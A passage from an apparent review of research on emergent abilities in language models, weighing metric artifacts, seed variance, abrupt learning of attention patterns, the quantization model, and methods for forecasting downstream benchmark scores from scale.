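Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption behind p^n is false, but defend the formula by arguing that its curves resemble the published ones. Multiplying token probabilities does not require independence, because the probability of a whole answer is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a question has only one acceptable answer and the model samples from its own probabilities, its chance of an exact match is therefore e^(−L), where L is the loss summed over the answer's tokens.

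The more serious error is to treat all questions as equally hard. Suppose a test has two questions with an average total loss of 5. The expected score is 0.7 per cent if both have a loss of 5, but 18 per cent if one has a loss of 1 and the other 9. A mixture of easy and hard questions therefore makes the average score rise earlier and more gently than p^n.

The formula p^n may also overstate how quickly accuracy falls as answers get longer. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue from earlier studies that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens account for most of the risk of error, and that a mistake on one of them tends to cause others. If the number of these key tokens grows slowly with length, a long answer need not be much harder than a short one. The team has not fitted its own formula to data, so its argument is a reason to doubt p^n for long texts rather than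 a tested replacement.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, did test a replacement. They gave three recent models about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, and measured how accuracy fell as the tasks got longer. The formula for independent errors fitted badly. In their own account, small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up together until they push the output past a threshold. In one simple case their formula becomes:

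accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

Here c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate for the model and prompt. The general version fitted almost every combination of model and task. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt made the model follow a fixed method.

With this formula, halving the noise rate on a task far too hard for the model roughly doubles its score. In the table above, the first halving of the loss multiplied the score by about 150. So if noise falls smoothly as models grow, exact match should rise much more gently than p^n predicts. Raju and Netrapalli varied task length, not model size, so nobody has yet checked this implication directly.

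These corrections make it harder to attribute a jump as steep as GPT-3's to the metric. If exact match should follow a gentler curve, the underlying loss must have fallen faster to produce that jump.

Hu and colleagues found a similar difficulty. They proved that if each step of a task improves as a power law at its own rate, the hardest steps increasingly hold back the overall score, so progress, measured by how fast −ln(score) shrinks, should slow down or at best stay steady. But on five of eight tasks that required models to learn odd patterns from examples, progress was smooth and sped up. They suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a task and that a better one takes over as the network grows. Each test had only 20 questions and the largest model had 2.4 billion parameters, so the finding needs repeating on a larger scale.

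### Multiple-choice questions

On a multiple-choice test, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right option out of four. The model answers correctly if it divides the other 0.6 equally among the wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them.

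The team tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the score tracked training compute. On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When the team divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the resulting shares into Brier scores made little difference, but converting them into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

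The problem arises when the calculation includes the probabilities of the wrong options. As models improve, they tend to give more probability to all the plausible options, including the wrong ones. Suppose that the probability of the right option rises from 0.01 to 0.02, while that of the only wrong option rises from 0.005 to 0.04. The loss on the right answer improves from 4.6 to 3.9, but its share of the two options' combined probability falls from 67 to 33 per cent, and the model now answers wrongly.

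Competition between options, or something like it, may explain a case that Wei considers especially strong evidence of emergence, in which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. A score that follows p^n can only rise as the loss falls, but a score that depends on competing options can fall first, even if every probability changes smoothly.

This analysis also qualifies the LaMDA result. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues removed LaMDA's jumps by switching to the Brier score, and they treated smoothness and predictability as much the same thing. The later study found that the Brier score, though continuous, tracked compute slightly less closely than the shares of probability it is calculated from. Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this, because shifts towards particular wrong options on different questions need not cancel out.

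### Choosing a metric

A smooth metric needs as much justification as a harsh one. Berti and colleagues take the sum 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one digit wrong, so its edit distance is small, but it is out by 7,000. An answer of 9725 would have the same edit distance and be out by 1. Stanford HAI complains that exact match treats a slip of one digit like an error of a billion digits, but edit distance also treats small and large errors alike when it ignores which digit is wrong.

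*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022), a paper about scoring search engines, explains that differences between scores can be compared only on an interval scale, where a given difference means the same amount of the attribute wherever it occurs, as it does for weights and distances. Calling an ability's arrival sharp compares such differences, because it means that one increase in a model's scale brought much more ability than the last. Nobody has shown that exact match, edit distance or log probability measures arithmetical ability on an interval scale. Until someone does, a steep curve under one metric and a gentle curve under another are both accurate descriptions of the same outputs.

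*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* draws the related conclusion that the dispute is about both the metric's mathematical form and what a score means for mastery of the task. Arguably, log probability describes what training changes, because training works directly on it, while exact match better describes what a user gets. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) question whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities. They note that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics, for instance in whether a random network contains a group of points all linked to each other.

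This freedom of choice could make the metric account as hard to refute as the strong scaling hypothesis. If a jump remains under one continuous metric, defenders of the account can always try another. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. Researchers would rescore a benchmark with a continuous measure, fit a curve to the models below the jump, predict the scale at which the ordinary score will rise sharply, and compare the prediction with the result. A jump in the continuous measure itself would count against the metric account. The test would be fairest if researchers chose the measure before seeing the results. Barez and colleagues review later experiments and conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

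### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly weakened the evidence that abilities emerge sharply. A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in exact match, so such a rise is no longer good evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. Anyone who believes it did has to find the jump in some other measure as well. The rise in exact match still shows a change in what the model can do for its users, and the metric account does not explain why the loss on some tasks falls so fast.

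Their argument is weaker evidence that abilities are predictable. In the invented example, a researcher who knew the formula and the losses of the first three models could have forecast scores of 29 and 54 per cent for the next two. A 10 per cent error in the forecast loss would have shifted either score by at most about 4 points. But such forecasts are reliable only if the loss on that task continues to follow its curve and the conversion from loss to score is correct. A smooth graph drawn after the models have been tested does not guarantee either condition.

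The strong scaling hypothesis lacks a general rule for turning loss into a score. For tasks with one short right answer, p^n is a first attempt at such a rule. A similar rule for multiple-choice tests would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether this is possible.

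## Whether sudden gains remain under a continuous metric

If abilities seem to emerge suddenly because the metric is harsh, they should emerge gradually under a continuous metric, where the score can change by any small amount. Schaeffer and colleagues found this for GPT-3's arithmetic and a few of LaMDA's tasks. Other teams have since found abilities that still emerge suddenly under continuous metrics, though mostly in small models.

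### Ability plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against a model's loss instead of its size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

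On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of math word problems).

The team then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, was less clear because it started to improve earlier. Du and colleagues explain this by comparing two models whose answers don't depend on the question. One always gives option A a probability of 1, and the other always gives each of the four options 0.25. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75. A model can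 therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and no model scored below 0.75 before the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same effect smoothed the BIG-bench results that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. They suppose that Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat blind guessing on those tasks.

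These results are better evidence for a sudden start than for a sudden leap, because scores rose gradually once they began to improve. On the invented curve used earlier for the power law, 1.7 + 2·C^(−0.15), loss reaches 2.2 at about 10,000 units of compute. An ability with this threshold would stay at chance through four tenfold increases in compute and then start to improve. Extending the flat part would give a bad forecast, as Wei argues, but the results don't imply a jump from failure to mastery. Du and colleagues scored the mathematical problems only by exact match, so multiplying token probabilities could explain the flat part on those two benchmarks.

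The agreement between models of different sizes supports the strong scaling hypothesis, as does the similar finding on BIG-bench tasks. However, the threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text mixture and tokenizer, and a different model family would have a different threshold. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Most scaling graphs show one training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed. They trained 200 models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained another 250 models per size to count from one number to another, using sequences of up to 30 numbers for training and 60 for testing.

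At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer problems and one with low accuracy. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, even with the same data and settings.

Exact match might have created these clusters, so the team also recorded the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaged it over the test problems. Like exact match, this measure depends on the token the model predicts worst, but it has no cut-off, and the clusters still appeared when the team used it.

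The team then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million parameters. Dozens of full training runs would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies of the finished model and gave each one new random values in its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained every copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

| MMLU's share of the extra training text | MMLU accuracy of the 80 copies |
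|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most copies |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or more for all copies |

At the 10 per cent mixture, the copies' losses on the right answers also formed two clusters. By Hartigan's dip test, fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples from a single-peaked distribution would show such a strong split (p < 0.001). The copies' losses on their training text formed a single smooth peak, which suggests the split was specific to the exam questions. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters showed no such split in accuracy on the same mixture, and consistently scored around 25 per cent or more.

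Guessing gets 25 per cent on questions with four options, but the copies in the low cluster scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a format all at once or not at all, which is weak evidence that it learns history or law the same way. The copies also shared most of their training, so they are only a rough substitute for independent runs. Format alone is unlikely to explain Du and colleagues' thresholds, since their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues think the exams have a threshold because the questions are harder.

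Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The example questions in the training data fitted both rules. Most three-layer models got about 70 per cent of the test questions right, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, and some scored 0. Their losses on the test questions also formed separate clusters.

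### A rising chance of success

Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden jumps to a gradual rise in the chance that a model learns a skill. Suppose that a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed run scores 0, and that the chance of success rises from 10 to 40 to 80 per cent over three model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
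| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The average score rises fairly smoothly, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. A laboratory that trained one model of each size would see a single jump in 72 per cent of cases (43 per cent at the large model and 29 per cent at the medium one). In another 14 per cent of cases, the score would drop at some point as the models grew. Two laboratories could therefore report different thresholds for the same ability without either making a mistake.

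Similarly, as the addition models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The one real break came at three layers, where some models managed the longer sums that no model with fewer layers could do. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity that the task requires. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

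Average scores can also fall because fewer runs succeed. When the team widened the counting models, average accuracy fell before it rose because fewer runs succeeded at the middle sizes, even though the successful runs kept improving. This is another possible explanation for the dips before sharp rises that Wei considers strong evidence of emergence.

However, the average does not always change smoothly. In the grammar experiment, the team varied the share of training text that favoured the correct rule. Average accuracy jumped from near 0 to about 80 per cent when that share reached 10 per cent.

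These findings complicate both views. The metric account doesn't explain why models of the same size with the same training data can have very different losses on the same task. General loss also poorly predicted which copies of Qwen could answer exam questions. Defenders of emergence, meanwhile, can't assume that a jump in a published graph marks the scale at which an ability becomes possible, because a smaller model might have learned it with a different seed.

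No one can predict whether a single training run will produce an ability of this kind, but the share of runs that produce it may be predictable. Advocates of the strong scaling hypothesis could forecast that share for each model size, and the forecast would be falsifiable. Testing it would be expensive because it would take many runs. If the true chance of success were 40 per cent, ten runs would give anywhere from two to six successes about nine times out of ten.

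### Leaps during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of such splits. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved during training). They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

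In their main test, the prompt contained a list of numbers followed by the same list without its last number, and the model had to supply that number. Some smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size with different seeds learned it at widely different times.

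The probability of the right token is a continuous metric, yet it stayed very small until it rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 0.7 per cent of the training run, so the rise may have been even faster than the data can show. The team saw similar rises in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right one of two names to finish a sentence.

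The leaps coincided with changes in the attention heads, the parts of a network that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Before the leap in the copying task, two of the heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended mostly to the previous token and the other to the place in the first list that the model needed to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the leap, the researchers ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use the later pattern while leaving the parameters unchanged. When they patched in the patterns of the 16 heads that had made the most difference, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. It had apparently learned most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right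 attention patterns.

An artificial task helps explain why such patterns might form abruptly. A one-layer network received 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each output bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. Knowing only two of those three bits doesn't help predict the output, so a partly correct attention pattern brings little benefit. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then fell in sudden steps as the network learned one output bit after another. When the team biased the attention towards the right inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

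This experiment also answers the objection that the Pythia graphs, which plot probability, could hide gradual progress before the jump. A probability that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and then to 0.01 looks flat beside a later value of 0.9, even though the loss falls by 2.3 at each step. In the artificial task, the team plotted the loss itself, and it still fell abruptly.

Networks with more heads learned the artificial tasks better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that each head had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding it. A network with 8 heads would then succeed 34 per cent of the time, and one with 32 heads 81 per cent. Steady growth in size could therefore produce the rising chance of success that Zhao and colleagues observed.

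The Pythia results cover elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the main tests used one prompt per task. When the team tried several copying prompts, the same model learned them at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one prompt. Only seven of the ten largest models could handle all the copying prompts. In those seven, the sets of important heads for two different prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent for randomly chosen heads. This suggests that the mechanism is partly shared between prompts.

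*PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the additional Pythia seeds, found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. According to Barez and colleagues, abilities generally emerged at similar stages in these runs. Performance on single prompts could still leap at random, because averaging over a benchmark's questions cancels out much of the variation.

Barez and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on in-context learning, which Lu and colleagues think explains many reported cases of emergence. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, since a model that uses the preceding text well should predict later tokens better. This continuous measure changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while attention heads that copy from earlier in the text were forming. The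 overall loss showed only a small bump. One-layer models did not normally develop in-context learning, but they did when the team altered the network so that the copying mechanism could fit into one layer.

A sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. In a controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues also review, many attention heads slowly developed copying behaviour, and their combined effect was a sharp change. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that models that saw each training example only once built up useful internal features gradually before they suddenly mastered the whole task.

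Not every claim of a sudden change during training is convincing. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the real words it produced rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and several other word statistics changed too, but the loss, which is continuous, showed no such break. They argue that so many simultaneous changes can't be an effect of the metric. But they calculated all of these statistics from the same division of the output into correct and incorrect words, and a word counted as correct only if every letter was right, which is a form of exact match.

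### Training time and scale

The leaps in Pythia happened while a single model was training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Abrupt learning during training can produce a jump in a graph of ability against model size, even if the effect of size is gradual. Suppose that models of four increasing sizes learn to copy a list at steps 200,000, 160,000, 120,000 and 80,000, and that every run stops at step 143,000, as Pythia's did. Only the two larger models will have learned to copy. If all the runs had continued to step 250,000, every model would have learned and the jump would disappear.

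The model size at which an ability appears may partly depend on how long the developers trained their models, which could be one reason why different model families acquire the same ability at different sizes. So although a sudden gain during training is evidence of discrete learning, it is not by itself evidence that the ability needs a large model.

Random timing also limits the rule that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Du and colleagues tested their models on thousands of questions but trained each of their three main models only once, so they could not see how much results vary between seeds.

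### Small jumps in a smooth loss curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how a network's overall loss could fall smoothly even if it learns individual skills abruptly. In its model, a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful in a large share of predictions and others very rarely, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

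Number the quanta from the most to the least often used, and suppose that predictions call for quantum k with a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)). Suppose also that a missing quantum always adds the same amount to the loss on the predictions that need it. For a network that has learned the first n quanta, the reducible loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the rest:

L − e ∝ (n+1)^(−(a+1)) + (n+2)^(−(a+1)) + … ≈ n^(−a) / a

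This is a power law in the number of quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calls this the key step in its version of the derivation. If the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, the reducible loss falls as N^(−a).

With a = 0.5, a network that has learned the 10 most common quanta lacks the one it needs for 24 per cent of predictions. This falls to 8 per cent with 100 quanta and 2.4 per cent with 1,000. The thousandth quantum is needed for about one prediction in 83,000, so learning it makes no visible difference to the overall loss. But the score would jump on a test made up entirely of questions that require it. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that individual abilities arrive smoothly.

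Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of those skills roughly followed the power law that the theory requires. One of the skills was continuing a numbered list, and Baherwani and colleagues later found that Pythia models learn this skill abruptly. According to Barez and colleagues, Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped training examples whose losses changed together and found that some groups improved suddenly at points where the average loss showed nothing unusual.

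The theory's prediction for data fits less well. If a network must see each quantum a fixed number of times to learn it, D tokens of text are enough to learn a number of quanta proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which implies an exponent of 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory also usually predicts too small an exponent for training time.

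The strong scaling hypothesis lacks an order in which abilities should appear, which the quantization model could provide. If researchers knew how often predictions require each of two skills, they could forecast which one a network will learn first. In practice, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out, researchers can identify the quanta only after training, and many of them don't correspond to skills a person would recognise. The model also treats skills as independent, although some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A skill that is common in the training text could therefore be learned late because it depends on a rare one.

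### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues would not call an ability emergent just because it appeared suddenly, even if the jump is real. They give the example of a computer program that works only when it is complete. Its performance jumps when the programmer adds the final loop, but that does not make its behaviour emergent. The copying task is similar in that, according to Baherwani and colleagues, a model needs both the head that attends to the previous token and the head that copies, so the ability can appear as soon as both are in place.

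Surprise is no better a criterion, because it depends on how much the observer knows about the training text. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that training on language may amount to programming a model to do tasks such as arithmetic. The more the training text contains about a subject, the weaker the case for calling the resulting ability emergent.

The simpler internal organisation that Krakauer and colleagues require must come down to a few variables that predict the behaviour and "screen off" lower-level details. This means that once someone knows the values of these variables, knowing the individual parameters would not improve the prediction. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

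- a new internal organisation forms as the system grows
- the system changes abruptly to a new organisation
- the system uses compressed representations of its data
- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities
- what it learns from one task helps it with different ones

Krakauer and colleagues consider one study of grammar a candidate for emergence because the loss fell sharply as the network formed an internal representation of sentence structure. They are less sure about a network that learned to represent an Othello board. Another team concluded that its apparent model of the board was a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used this model to choose legal moves.

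The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found meet part of this standard. The rule "find the matching place in the first list and copy the number there" is far simpler than a description of millions of parameters. The patching experiment also showed that the patterns affect the model's answer, and this kind of evidence was weak in the Othello case.

But the experiment did not show that this description is enough to predict whether a model will succeed without knowing about the rest of the network. The researchers patched in attention patterns recorded on the test prompt itself, and they chose the 16 heads that helped most on that prompt. A stricter test would identify the copying heads on some prompts and use them to predict which new prompts each model will get right. If two models had equally good copying heads but different success rates, something else in the network would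 matter too. The limited overlap between the important heads for different prompts suggests that this may be the case.

The condition about growth is also in doubt. Some small Pythia models formed the same kinds of pattern as larger ones, though later and less reliably, so the organisation was not new to large models. In the artificial task, the attention patterns match the rule much more clearly, but the researchers had built that rule into the training data. Krakauer and colleagues are reluctant to call a property emergent when training has in effect programmed it.

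Their standard for emergence leaves open how much simpler the internal description must be, how accurate its predictions must be, and how many of the five conditions are enough. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether its abilities are emergent. The standard also separates emergence from the claim about scale, since a small network could meet it and a large one could suddenly gain a dangerous ability without meeting it.

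## Whether abilities can be predicted before a larger model is trained

The strong scaling hypothesis would make refutable predictions if its advocates had a rule for predicting a large model's abilities from the results of smaller models. Researchers have proposed several such rules. They are often accurate once a score has begun to rise, but much less reliable at predicting when it will start to rise.

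### From compute to loss to score

The standard method has two steps. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a power law to their losses and extend it to the compute they plan to use for the large model. They then fit a second curve, which converts loss into a score on one task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examine a common choice for this second curve:

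y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the held-out loss, and the constants a, b and c differ from task to task. If accuracy rises as loss falls, c is negative and b is roughly the score from guessing. Plotting the score against exp(c·x) instead of x turns the curve into a straight line, which researchers can extend to lower losses.

The table applies the formula to the invented loss curve 1.7 + 2·C^(−0.15) and a test with four options per question, using a = 4, c = −1 and b = 0.25.

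| Compute | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.70 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 82% |

A mistake in the first step carries over into the second. Leaving out the floor, as in the earlier example, gives a predicted loss of 1.86 at 10,000 units, and therefore a predicted accuracy of 87 per cent instead of 69. The second step can also fail by itself. This formula only allows the score to move in one direction, so it can't represent a score that falls before it rises.

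### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported reliable scaling on downstream tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, showed smooth and predictable improvement. The team sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular behaviour:

| Behaviour | What happens as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
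| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction |
| Noisy | The score improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat, then rises steeply |

The figure of 39 per cent depends on defining "predictable" as a close fit to a straight line after a transformation such as the exponential above. A breakthrough task might still be predictable with an S-shaped curve and enough models. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and point out that neural networks were also notoriously hard to train until researchers learned to do it reliably.

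The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the two groups followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better for a given loss on C4, while those trained on C4 looked better for a given loss on code. This is probably because RedPajama contains far more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it much in conversation.

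The format of the test matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both studies used, and showed three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, though the models and the task's wording also differed. Scores on MMLU rose in both studies, but the curves had different shapes.

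Results on the third task, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, suggest that some irregularity comes from poor data. Magnusson's results showed no trend because the models had similar losses, but a trend appeared over the wider range of losses in Gadre's. So a task with no trend in one study may still be predictable, though a clean curve in one study may not hold in another.

If no single formula fits every task, a more flexible predictor might do better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 9,504 records of how accuracy changed during training. The network used a model's accuracy over the first 20 per cent of a training run, and the probabilities the model assigned to individual tokens of held-out text, to predict accuracy over the rest of the run. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with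 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. A version of the network that saw only average probabilities did worse, which suggests that averaging discards useful information. But the method needs the first fifth of the run, so it can't forecast a model's abilities before training begins.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of an ability comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, the company registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using this formula:

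average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its prediction of GPT-4's pass rate was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

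This forecast is the kind of evidence that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find missing. It predicted a particular ability at a particular scale, and it could have failed, as it did in one part. But OpenAI's choice of problems limits the forecast's relevance to emergence. To estimate very low pass rates, the company had to fit only problems that every model solved at least once, given many attempts. This leaves out problems that small models never solve, which are the best place to look for a new ability. OpenAI also published the forecast and the result together, and kept the model's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

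The same report gives an example of a trend that would have misled forecasters. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must decide whether a bet was worth taking, judging by its expected value and ignoring how it turned out. Paying $10 for a 90 per cent chance of $100 is a good bet even for someone who loses. The solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, small models score about as well as guessing, and scores drop below that level at around 10^22 operations of training compute. Extending this trend would have suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

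### Forecasts from public models and from compute alone

Ruan and colleagues' 2024 paper on observational scaling laws avoids training a series of models. The team inferred a few underlying measures of capability from the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models. Model families differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, but the relation is regular within each family. Another curve converts the capability measures into a score on a more complex task. The team reported that this method could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) from simpler benchmarks.

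That result shows that one set of scores can predict another, but an untrained model has no scores. To forecast its abilities, researchers must also assume that it will use compute as efficiently as earlier models in its family.

Other researchers skip the step through loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

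−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Each time compute rises by a fixed factor, −ln Q shrinks by a fixed proportion. For exact match, p^n gives the same curve if the loss on the answer falls towards zero as a power law of compute. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval also has this form.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs with at most 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict accuracy on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on the GSM8K word problems. In a comparison with two versions of the two-step method, the direct formula's average error was about a third as large. They attribute the difference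 to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

This success is compatible with Lourie, Hu and Cho's irregular results. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and a single training method, and fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than guessing. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. The formula therefore forecasts how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. Results also depend on the training text, since models that the team trained only on C4 stayed at chance in programming and mathematics, although they improved on general questions.

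### Equal loss and equal ability

Du and colleagues had found that models with the same loss got similar scores when their training text was the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this idea with more than 6,000 checkpoints from models with different designs, sizes and training text. They measured each model's loss on ordinary held-out text and on the right answers to downstream tasks. The second loss followed a shifted power law of the first:

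L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on that text can reach. Changing the training text moved the whole curve substantially, while changing the model's size, design or optimisation settings hardly moved it. Four of the study's models, each with about 420 million parameters, illustrate the difference. Llama and Mamba are quite different network designs, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

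| Design | Training text | Average held-out loss | Loss on right MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 |

All four have nearly the same average loss on ordinary text, yet the models trained on educational pages are far better at predicting the answers to exam questions. This counts against any version of the strong hypothesis in which loss determines ability regardless of training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also reports that models with the same validation loss can perform differently on downstream tasks.

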